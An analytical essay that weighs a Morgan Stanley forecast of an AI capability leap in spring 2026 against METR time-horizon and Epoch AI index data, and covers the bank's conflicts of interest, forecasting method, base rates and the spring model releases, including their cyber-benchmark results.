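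Progress has been faster since 2024 even on the old tasks, which suggests that the acceleration was real. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at about tenfold a year and credited it to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Labs could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small share of their compute. The essay predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share was no longer small. Someone could therefore accept the fast trend and still expect progress to slow next, rather than speed up as the bank forecast.

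Some researchers doubted even the exponential trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) challenges METR's conclusion, which rests partly on how closely its data fit an exponential (an R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). A close fit to past data is weak evidence about the future, because the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. METR replies that it has seen no sign of slowing, and that without one, small changes in the data could shift the estimated top of an S-curve almost anywhere.

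### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's two-line analysis did not test a smooth curve that steepens continuously. Two straight lines can approximate such a curve quite well, but the difference matters a great deal for the bank's forecast. After a one-off break the pace stays constant, whereas a smooth upward curve would keep getting steeper through 2026, as Morgan Stanley expected.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on 16 April, made this comparison with four measures:

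- the ECI
- METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming

It fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line, which for the time horizons means steady exponential growth, since they were already on a logarithmic scale. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allowed for both a sudden jump and a change of slope. A third could bend once, at whatever point best fitted the data. The other five bent upwards continuously, from a line with a slight logarithmic acceleration, through a quadratic, a power law and an exponential, to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

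More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. It fitted the curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors on later results, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated this. The main test was the average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its broad conclusions held in all four.

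Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023. On those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that labs had not been training for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

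Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated, but the acceleration came with the first reasoning models in 2024, and in the best-fitting description those models have improved at a constant rate since. This is the strongest evidence for the steady view, though it is not conclusive. On each measure, some of the continuously accelerating curves predicted about as well, and Epoch AI said it could not settle on a precise growth rate. Reasoning models had existed for only about a year and a half, too short a time to distinguish steady improvement from slight acceleration.

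There is also a theoretical reason to expect growth to become faster than exponential eventually. METR pointed out in its January note that an AI that could do everything a human can would have an infinite time horizon, which no steady exponential ever reaches. But that argument doesn't imply a date, so it offers little support for a breakthrough in April to June in particular.

Epoch AI's main caveat is that the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Labs have concentrated on these subjects because reinforcement learning needs automatic checking. Progress in law, management or nursing may have sped up less, or not at all. This weakens the steady view as a description of AI in general, but it is a bigger problem for the bank's forecast, which covered the whole economy.

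### Fifteen hours against eight

Byrd's most specific evidence that progress was already beating the trend was METR's figure of about 15 hours, when he had expected about eight. On Morgan Stanley's podcast of 27 February, he didn't name the model but said the result came out "about a week ago". METR had added Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to its results exactly a week earlier. The figure matches Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours according to METR's announcement.

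The announcement gave a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours, which Byrd left out. Eight hours is well inside it, so the measurement could not show that the model had beaten the trend. METR had warned about this a month before. In the January note, one of the original paper's main authors wrote "I really have no idea" whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5, then measured at 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In Byrd's favour, the author also explained that comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks.

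Four days after Byrd spoke, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty on steep curves had made every curve a little too flat, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 11 hours 59 minutes.

In its March note, METR then examined how much the figure depended on other choices, and one of its examples shows how fragile the figure was. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Better performance would have lowered the estimate because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and push its midpoint further out.

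The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of them are public, and without those the horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of four research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR considers the high scores legitimate, but the result still depends heavily on a handful of tasks. The human times are also noisy, and the longest are likely to be overestimates. METR's rough adjustment for this lowers the horizon too.

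| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| First announcement, 20 February | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction of 3 March | 12.0 hours |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

METR considers the noise adjustment very uncertain, and none of the lower figures is clearly more accurate than 12 hours. But three of them are below the eight hours Byrd gave as the trend.

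Opus 4.6's result is much less surprising at 80% reliability. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that on METR's 80% chart, Opus 4.6 lies on a straight line through OpenAI's earlier o3 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 had shown a similar gap between its 50% and 80% results. Its 80% horizon was just 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figures can also be inaccurate, since an overly flat curve lowers them while raising the 50% figures. METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. A leap that appears at only one reliability level may therefore come from the shape of the curve.

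Byrd did not explain how he got the eight-hour figure, but he cited a doubling every seven months, and METR had published its faster trends four weeks earlier. The table shows what each doubling time, starting from three earlier models, would have predicted for 5 February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

| Starting model and its 50% horizon | Doubling in 196 days | In 131 days | In 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
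| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 60 minutes | 3 hours | 6 hours | 15 hours |
| GPT-5, August 2025: 214 minutes | 7 hours | 9 hours | 15 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: 320 minutes | 7 hours | 8 hours | 9 hours |

Byrd's figure of eight hours is reasonable for the older, slower trend. But extending the trend since 2024 from two of the three starting points gives a 15-hour model in February. His comparison shows that progress had become faster than one doubling every seven months, which METR's January figures had already shown. It gives little reason to think the pace had changed again in early 2026.

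The best argument for Byrd's reading is the size of the latest gain. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that even the corrected 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months before. Doubling in two months is faster than any of METR's trends. But with confidence intervals this wide, two consecutive records can easily look like a leap or a stall by chance.

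### Why a steady trend can still surprise people

Morgan Stanley could answer this argument with Wigg's remark, on its 28 April podcast, that the market thinks in straight lines. Steady exponential growth would shock anyone who expects a straight line. Between February and November 2025, METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Opus 4.5, a gain of 260 minutes in nine months. An investor who expected the same monthly gain to continue would have predicted a little under nine hours for the end of June 2026. If the estimates instead doubled every 131 days, with no acceleration, they would reach about 17 hours, nearly twice that.

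Whether such a trend counts as "non-linear" depends on the scale. The same progress is roughly linear when measured in ECI points and exponential when measured in hours of human work. At the rates above, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a gain of about 5 or 6 ECI points.

The reply defends the claim that investors would be surprised, but it weakens the rest of the forecast. If a steady trend is enough to surprise them, a tenfold increase in compute is not needed to explain the surprise, which could have come in any quarter. The forecast also becomes harder to check, because the steady trend would take METR's measure to about 17 hours by the end of June, and METR has warned since May that its results above 16 hours are unreliable.

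Investors may not have been expecting linear progress, either. A week before Wigg's remark, The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) described AI researchers and Wall Street investors as studying METR's chart "with Talmudic intensity". At least some of the bank's clients had probably seen the exponential trend already, although they had not necessarily priced it into shares.

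## How far to trust a bank's forecast about AI

Most people who read about the March forecast couldn't check it against Epoch AI's curves or METR's error bars, so they had to rely on Morgan Stanley's reputation. The bank was earning a lot of money from the boom it described.

### What the bank earned from AI

By late 2025, much of this money came from debt. When a company issues bonds, a bank finds the buyers and takes a fee. Between October and mid-December, Morgan Stanley led or co-led about $65 billion of bond deals for data centres and other AI projects, more than any other large US bank, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Climbs Debt Rankings as Go-To Bank for AI Bonanza* (2025). Duarte, Seligson and Scigliuzzo (2025) reported in *Morgan Stanley considers offloading some of its data-center exposure* that the bank arranged over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity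 for Hyperion, a Meta data centre in Louisiana.

The bank kept only a small part of the value of those deals. Its revenue from underwriting all kinds of debt was $785 million in the last quarter of 2025, up 93% from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Tops Investment-Banking Forecast on Debt Haul* (2026).

The bank also had reason to expect more of this business. Its strategists forecast that big cloud companies would spend about $3 trillion on data centres through 2028 and could pay for only half of it from cash flow. They would borrow most of the rest. In December, some investors were already hinting that they could not absorb much more debt. A forecast of much better models by June was useful to anyone selling that debt, and the March note advised clients to invest in AI infrastructure.

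In 2026 the bank earned large fees from share offerings too. It made roughly $100 million from the June listing of SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, and $113 million from Anthropic's listing in November, according to *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* (Chittum, 2026). The Anthropic figure matches the company's prospectus, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026) cites for the bank's allocation of 200.9 million shares and a fee of about 56 cents a share. The bank was also a lead underwriter for the chipmaker Cerebras and helped run a share sale by Alphabet, Google's parent, Biswas and Bautzer reported for Reuters in July.

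The Anthropic fee was still a possibility in March. On 1 June, Fortune (2026) reported that Morgan Stanley was a likely candidate for key roles in the Anthropic and OpenAI listings. Two days later, PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that the bank had won work on Anthropic's listing. In March, the bank was therefore probably hoping for business from some of the labs whose progress it was forecasting. There is no evidence that this influenced Byrd.

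The two listing fees total about 0.3% of the bank's 2025 revenue, which Euromoney's *The world's best investment bank 2026* puts at $70.6 billion. But the bank had more to gain than the fees, because a listing also makes employees and early investors rich, and they need someone to manage their money. In the third quarter of 2026, clients brought a net $232 billion of new assets to Morgan Stanley's wealth management business. Just over half of that was connected with share listings, according to 张's article *摩根士丹利Q3净营收203.4亿美元超预期，股票交易收入劲升41%* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

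In December 2025 the bank held early talks about a "significant risk transfer", in which outside investors would take on part of any losses on a set of its loans to AI infrastructure businesses. This is ordinary banking and doesn't contradict the forecast, since a better model does not guarantee that any particular data centre will repay its lenders. But it does show that the bank wanted to limit how much AI risk it held.

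### What US rules require

The rules on research date largely from the dot-com crash. Investigators found that analysts at several banks had recommended shares to the public to win business for their banking colleagues, and that some had privately disparaged the same shares. In 2003, ten firms, including Morgan Stanley, agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle the cases.

The main rule today is Rule 2241 of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. Under it, investment bankers may not supervise analysts, set their pay or review their reports before publication. Analysts may not help pitch for deals, and a bank may not promise a company favourable research or pay an analyst for a particular transaction. A bank that underwrites a new listing must wait at least ten days before publishing research on the company. A separate Securities and Exchange Commission regulation requires analysts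 to certify that the views in a report are their own.

These rules prevent the most blatant abuses, but analysts still have a general financial interest in the bank's success. In February, the team behind the forecast published *Mapping AI's Rate of Change* (Byrd, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), which discloses that analysts' pay depends partly on "overall investment banking revenues", though not on individual deals. Its first page warns that the bank "does and seeks to do business with companies covered" and that investors should treat the research as only one factor in a decision.

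FINRA also makes banks publish a table that compares their ratings with their client lists. In January 2026, 28% of the companies that Morgan Stanley rated as a buy had paid it for investment banking in the previous 12 months, compared with 15% of those it rated as a sell. This gap would probably exist even if every analyst were impartial, because growing companies earn better ratings and raise more money, though analysts may also be kinder to clients.

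The rules are also designed mainly for recommendations on individual shares. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public shares in March, so neither had a rating to compare with later prices.

### Executives as sources

Much of the forecast's illustrative detail, and some of its timing, came from people who sell AI or the chips it runs on. Several of them were guests at the bank's own conference. Such events let fund managers meet executives, and a host that wants those executives to return, and perhaps to hire the bank, has little reason to question them hard on stage.

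The bigger problem is that enthusiasm from an AI executive is weak evidence even when it is sincere. Suppose an investor thought in February that there was a 30% chance of an unusual leap by June. Suppose also that lab executives would sound "extremely bullish" 95% of the time if a leap was coming and 85% of the time if progress was merely going to continue. Hearing them sound bullish should then raise the investor's estimate from 30% to about 32%. (The percentages are made up, but the result will be similar whenever executives would have said much the same either way.)

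The executives' dates are better evidence, but Byrd had heard them before he gave his own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

### How to write a forecast that can fail

Byrd did not attach a probability to the leap, choose a unit for capability or say what result would have shown him wrong. The bank's forecasts about shares are more precise, so anyone can check them later. In the February report, for example, it gave Spotify a price target of $775 when the share stood at $476, and it defined its top rating as a better risk-adjusted return than a stated benchmark over 12 to 18 months.

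A forecaster could have put the AI prediction in a similar form:

There is a 65% chance that the best Epoch Capabilities Index score among models released from 1 April to 30 June 2026 will be at least 8 points above the best score among models released earlier, according to the figures on Epoch AI's website on 31 August 2026.

The threshold is 8 points because the index had been rising by about 4 a quarter, and 8 is double that. It is also slightly larger than the uncertainty interval around a leading model's score, so noise is less likely to determine the result. The August date leaves time for testing, and taking both scores from the same day avoids a dispute if Epoch AI revises its scale. The 65% is invented, since Byrd never gave a figure.

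The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 65% scores 0.12 if the leap comes and 0.42 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If we read the bank's unqualified "will become evident" as 100%, it would score 0, the best possible, if the leap comes and 1, the worst possible, if it doesn't.

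One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time. With dozens of forecasts, you can check whether events called 65% likely happen about 65% of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used this kind of measurement to identify "superforecasters", the roughly 2% of participants in a US intelligence forecasting tournament who did consistently and exceptionally well. Nobody can measure Byrd's record this way from statements like the one in March.

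### Starting from base rates

On 10 February, the day Byrd talked on the podcast about the labs' tenfold increase in compute, two of his colleagues published a much more sceptical analysis. Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan work at Counterpoint Global, part of the Morgan Stanley division that manages clients' money. In *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026), they asked how often companies had achieved the growth that AI companies were now predicting.

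They start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar past cases, and adjust it as new evidence arrives. Bayes' theorem gives the exact size of the adjustment, as in the example of the bullish executives above.

OpenAI had sales of $3.7 billion in 2024 and projected $145 billion for 2029, which requires growth of 108% a year for five years. Mauboussin and Callahan studied 18,897 five-year periods between 1950 and 2024 in which a US public company started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in today's money. Average sales growth was 7% a year, and no company reached 108%.

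Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a base rate of zero, so forecasters substitute a small number. One convention is 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of past cases, which gives about 0.005% here. Mauboussin and Callahan then considered reasons to raise the estimate, such as ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months and OpenAI's growth of about 250% in 2025, but still concluded that OpenAI had a low probability of meeting its projection.

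The same approach would have suited the March forecast. The natural comparison is with the eight or so quarters since the pace of AI progress changed in 2024. If the index had not risen by twice its usual amount in any of them, the same formula would give a starting estimate of 10%. Byrd would then have needed to argue that the new chips justified a much higher one. He might have succeeded, but readers would have seen how much his forecast depended on them.

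Construction delays could also push back a breakthrough, since labs can't train on chips until the data centre that houses them is finished. Mauboussin and Callahan cite economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 large projects, of which only 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. That base rate is probably too pessimistic for data centres, since many have modular designs, which tend to go better.

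The method adjusts too slowly when something new happens. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025, and according to Fortune the company told investors it would pass $50 billion by the summer of 2026. Annualised revenue scales up a short period to a full year, so it is not quite comparable with annual sales. If Anthropic reached $50 billion and then grew about 33% a year for four more years, it would match the five-year growth rate that none of the 18,897 cases had reached. An investor who relied strictly on the base rate would have been badly wrong about Anthropic, whatever happens to OpenAI.

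A base rate also depends on which past cases it includes. In October another Morgan Stanley team argued that Wall Street had underestimated earlier computing cycles by 38% on average, according to *Morgan Stanley’s favorite AI stock is 92% exposed* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That average covers only four cases, PCs, the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing. All four were great successes, so the average is little help in estimating how often investors overestimate a technology that disappoints.

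### Reasons to take the bank seriously

A financial interest in AI does not make Morgan Stanley's forecast wrong. Almost everyone with detailed knowledge of AI spending has some stake in it, and ignoring them all would leave only people who know less. The bank's interest also explains only part of what it said. It gave Morgan Stanley a reason to be optimistic about AI in general, but a forecast without dates would have served that interest better because it would have been harder to check. Byrd also volunteered that the timing was partly speculation, which made the forecast less persuasive.

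The bank's best claim to special knowledge is its work on chips, leases and power. In the October report, for example, its analysts estimated that large cloud companies and AI cloud providers would spend $1.58 trillion in 2027. About $195 billion of that, or an eighth, was for data-centre leases that never appear as capital spending in a cash flow statement. The analysts also noted that Amazon had raised its spending plan by about $20 billion mostly because memory had become more expensive, with no change in what it planned to build. Someone looking only at the spending total would have mistaken the increase for more computing power.

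Conflict-of-interest rules limit this knowledge. Morgan Stanley's bankers had arranged the financing for Hyperion, and in summer 2025 the bank gathered energy firms, technology companies and investors in California for an event called "Power Palooza", according to the full Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives (2025). But the bank states that its research uses public information and may not reflect what its bankers know. Byrd's advantage was a large staff with the time and skill to piece together scattered public records, which is valuable but less so than the inside view some readers may have imagined.

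A bank's concern for its reputation is a weaker guarantee that its forecast is sound. Its analysts depend on clients' trust, and a forecast with a public deadline could embarrass the bank if it clearly failed. But Morgan Stanley stated no measure of a breakthrough, so almost any good new model could count as a success.

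## Whether capabilities jumped between April and June 2026

Judging Morgan Stanley's forecast requires a measure of capability from another source. The best models in June were much better than the best models in March, but it is less clear that the improvement exceeded the trend. Most of the evidence for an extra jump comes from one company, Anthropic, and from two skills, programming and hacking. Whether capability doubled depends on the unit of measurement.

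### What the five labs released

Byrd expected a "big reveal" from all five big American developers. The table shows their main releases from April to June, with Epoch AI's scores for them on the Epoch Capabilities Index as of 1 September. The last column gives each lab's best score before April.

| Date | Model | Lab | Score | Lab's previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | none | 155.0 |
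| 8 April | Muse Spark | Meta | 152.6 | 133.0 |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 155.9 | 155.0 |
| 17 April | Grok 4.3 Beta | xAI | 149.2 | 152.1 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 158.6 |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 154.4 | 154.6 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 157.7 | 155.0 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 (Fable 5) | 155.0 |
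| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 155.9 | 155.0 |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The public had to wait for Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but has extra safety guardrails, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic released anything that fits the forecast. Google's new model was from its smaller, cheaper Flash line and scored about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it had released in February. xAI's new model scored below its February model. Meta made the largest gain, almost 20 points in a year, but it started so far behind that its Muse Spark still scored slightly lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December.

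Strong models did arrive in the spring, as Byrd predicted, but they set new records no more often than models had in the previous two quarters. Two models set a new record on Epoch AI's index from April to June, compared with two in the previous quarter and three in the quarter before that.

### How much better the new models were

AI models improved most at programming. In March, GPT-5.4 solved 57.7% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, the software engineering test on which it had barely beaten its predecessor. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 77.8%, according to the newsletter Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, and its Fable 5 solved 80.3%, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58.6%, so only Anthropic's models made a large gain.

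Some of the gain may come from memorised solutions. Anthropic had an AI judge estimate how likely it was that Mythos Preview had memorised each solution, and the median estimate on SWE-Bench Pro was 42%. Point Estimate notes that this is higher than the 35% for SWE-bench Verified, an older test that SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to improve on. Either solutions to the newer test had leaked into the training data or the judge's estimates are unreliable. Anthropic believes memorisation does not explain most of the gain.

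Scores on other tests rose less. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Mythos Preview raised the best score without web search from 46.4% to 56.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line tasks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored about 82%. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 on its general index, nearly five points above GPT-5.5, the highest-scoring model from any other lab.

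Progress slowed during the forecast window on GDPval, the test the bank's strategists had used as their main example of acceleration. GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of tasks, according to *AI Benchmark Update* (2026), up from 83.0% for GPT-5.4 seven weeks earlier. The odds rose from 4.9 to 5.6 successes per failure. If they had kept doubling every three months, they would have reached about 7, a score of 88%. *AI Benchmark Update* is a weak source, since it also puts Fable 5 at 81 on the Artificial Analysis index, 16 points above the score that company published. GPT-5.5 is also only one model, and human graders often disagree with each other and may not notice small improvements near the top of the scale.

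### An ordinary quarter on Epoch AI's index

A general index is a better guide to the overall pace than any one of these tests, provided all the scores come from the same version, because Epoch AI revises the scores in its index as it adds results. Between Gemini 3 Pro in November and GPT-5.5 Pro in April, scores rose at a rate of about 20 points a year in the September version, but about 14 in the version used in Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models.

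In the September version of the index, the best score rose from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December to 162.5 for Fable 5 on 9 June. That is 7.4 points in 180 days, or 15 points a year. Measuring from Gemini 3 Pro, three weeks earlier, gives 17 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a pace of 15.5 points a year since April 2024, and in September it estimated 14 for reasoning models. The best score was therefore rising at about the usual rate, or slightly faster.

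The quarterly gains in the best score are similar:

| Quarter | Best score at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| January to March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| April to June 2025 | 147.5 | 2.9 |
| July to September 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 |
| October to December 2025 | 155.1 | 5.1 |
| January to March 2026 | 158.6 | 3.5 |
| April to June 2026 | 162.5 | 3.9 |

The average gain is 3.7 points, so the quarter Byrd picked was almost exactly average. Two earlier quarters had larger gains. The sample forecast in the previous section, a gain of at least 8 points, would have failed by a wide margin.

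Epoch AI's published trend line is a slightly unfair standard because Epoch AI included the spring models when fitting it. A straight line fitted only to the 11 record-setting reasoning models released before April rises 13.4 points a year and predicts a best score of 159.4 on 23 April and 161.1 on 9 June. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.3 points above this line, equal to about two months of progress, and Fable 5 scored 1.4 points above it, equal to about five weeks. Both predictions lie inside the models' uncertainty intervals, which are about six points wide, so the results are consistent with either a small acceleration or none.

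The forecast does no better under the looser deadline Byrd gave in April, the end of summer. No model Epoch AI had scored by 1 September beat Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July, were each about two points below the trend line.

The best objection to this evidence is that the index includes the flawed SWE-bench Verified and leaves out SWE-Bench Pro, the test on which Anthropic's new models did best. A reader who cares mainly about software engineering could reasonably say that the index does not capture the most important change of the spring.

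### Six months of progress in two on Anthropic's index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, from different benchmarks, some of them internal. Mythos Preview was a clear leap on that version. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated it as about six months of progress in the two months since Claude Opus 4.6. Point Estimate put the model five to seven months ahead of the trend in Anthropic's earlier scores, a larger leap than Todd's estimate. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview almost six points above that trend and Opus 4.7, released nine days later, only about one point above it, well within the normal scatter.

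The two indexes differ partly because of their starting points. Anthropic's chart compares Anthropic's models only with one another. In March the company was behind, with Opus 4.6 scoring 155.0 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.4 Pro scoring 158.6. A company that goes from second place to first can make six months of progress in two months while the best model from any company improves at its usual rate.

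Epoch AI has not published a score for Mythos Preview, but Point Estimate calculated one by running the model's published results through Epoch AI's code. The estimate was 160.4 with Epoch AI's usual benchmarks, and 161.5 with SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified and a few other benchmarks added. Both estimates put the model one or two months ahead of the trend across all labs. The uncertainty range for the first runs from one month behind the trend to nearly four months ahead.

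The choice of benchmarks explains more of the difference. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agentic work (long tasks that a model does on its own), while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics. He thought Anthropic's index mattered more because skill at programming and agentic work could help AI companies speed up their own research.

The pace of improvement also depends on which release dates are used. Trend lines normally use the day a model becomes generally available, and Mythos Preview never did. Counting from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 instead, Anthropic gained 7.5 points on Epoch AI's index in four months. That is about six months of progress at the trend rate, so it is still faster than the trend, but much less dramatic than six months of progress in two months.

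Later evidence suggests that Anthropic's progress did speed up, but that this began before the spring. In November, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). That would put the acceleration half a year before the forecast window. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Mythos, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, also fits quite well. That pattern supports Morgan Stanley's forecast better because it puts the jump in April. The chart has too few models to choose between the two readings with much confidence.

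### METR's test reaches its limit

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and published the result on 8 May. It estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, so METR gives no precise figures above that length.

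Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in early February. At METR's trend since 2023, which is a doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached about 16.5 hours by 7 April. At the faster trend since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, it would have reached about 19 hours. Both figures fit the result easily, and so would a horizon twice as long.

METR's interval was too wide to rule out either of two very different predictions. On the day Anthropic announced the model, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted about 16 hours, based on the relationship between general test scores and METR's results for earlier models. Todd predicted about 40 hours using Anthropic's index.

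The 80% horizon is more informative because METR has many more tasks of the relevant length. It was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, compared with about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. The ratio is 2.7, or 1.4 doublings, and the two announcements were 61 days apart:

61 days ÷ 1.41 doublings ≈ 43 days per doubling

METR's trends predicted 97 to 113 minutes at 80% reliability by 7 April, so Mythos Preview made four to six months' progress in two months. Blockchain.News also reports that the median prediction for the end of 2026 was three hours, so the result came about eight months earlier than forecasters expected. Of all the general measures, this one best supports Morgan Stanley's forecast.

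If the 50% horizon was close to 16 hours, the model had improved much more at 80% reliability than at 50%, so it had mostly stopped failing at shorter tasks. That may be more useful than an occasional success on a very long task to someone who wants to hand over work without checking all of it.

A doubling time based on two models is very sensitive to errors in either one, and Opus 4.6's 80% figure may have been too low, because METR had found that its fitted curves can understate 80% horizons by as much as half. The result also depends on the end date. If the same gain is counted to 9 June, when the public got a model of this class, the doubling time is 88 days, almost exactly the existing trend. On the other hand, METR tested an early version, and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was stronger, at least at hacking.

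METR's results page also had a large gap for the quarter, with no time horizon listed for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. The evidence for a jump on this measure comes from a single model.

### Hacking

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public mainly because it can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried the model on two simulated computer networks. To take control of each network, the model has to work out a long chain of steps on its own.

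The easier network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and Anthropic says it would take a human expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 soon did so in 2 of 10, effectively a tie. Point Estimate adds that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the steps in its best attempt. Calling Mythos Preview the "first to finish" therefore exaggerates the improvement. The institute also pointed out that its networks had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

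Point Estimate pooled the results on this and several other cyber tests and concluded in May that Mythos Preview was less than one month ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 slightly more than one month ahead. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of Epoch's index and estimated larger leads of seven months for Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and about three months for GPT-5.5.

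The two analyses disagree largely because they used different data. Testers had run some of the first evaluations on an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Both models also scored so close to the maximum on several of the older tests that the results could not separate them. Epoch AI had results for the stronger April version and for newer, harder tests. The April version completed the institute's harder network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. Epoch AI's estimate is better because it covers the model that Anthropic's partners were using.

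Epoch AI's estimate applies mainly to writing exploits. Epoch found much weaker evidence of a leap in discovering flaws, since earlier models were already good at this. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. In June, large organisations disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws as the previous record, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but they were also spending far more on looking for them.

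Exploit writing is the clearest example of an above-trend jump in the forecast window. But it is a narrow skill that Morgan Stanley had not singled out, and anyone who checks enough skills afterward will usually find one that jumped.

### Todd's five indicators

Todd's essay is useful because, before most of the results were in, he listed five things to check over the following three months. He thought an acceleration might have begun but that it was too early to tell.

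| What to watch | Position in spring | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon | About 6 hours expected if the leap on Anthropic's index was real | About 3 hours |
| The next one or two big releases on Epoch AI's index | Mythos Preview roughly on trend | GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 slightly above, within the margin of error |
| Anthropic's revenue | Growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold for OpenAI | Probably still on the faster trend |
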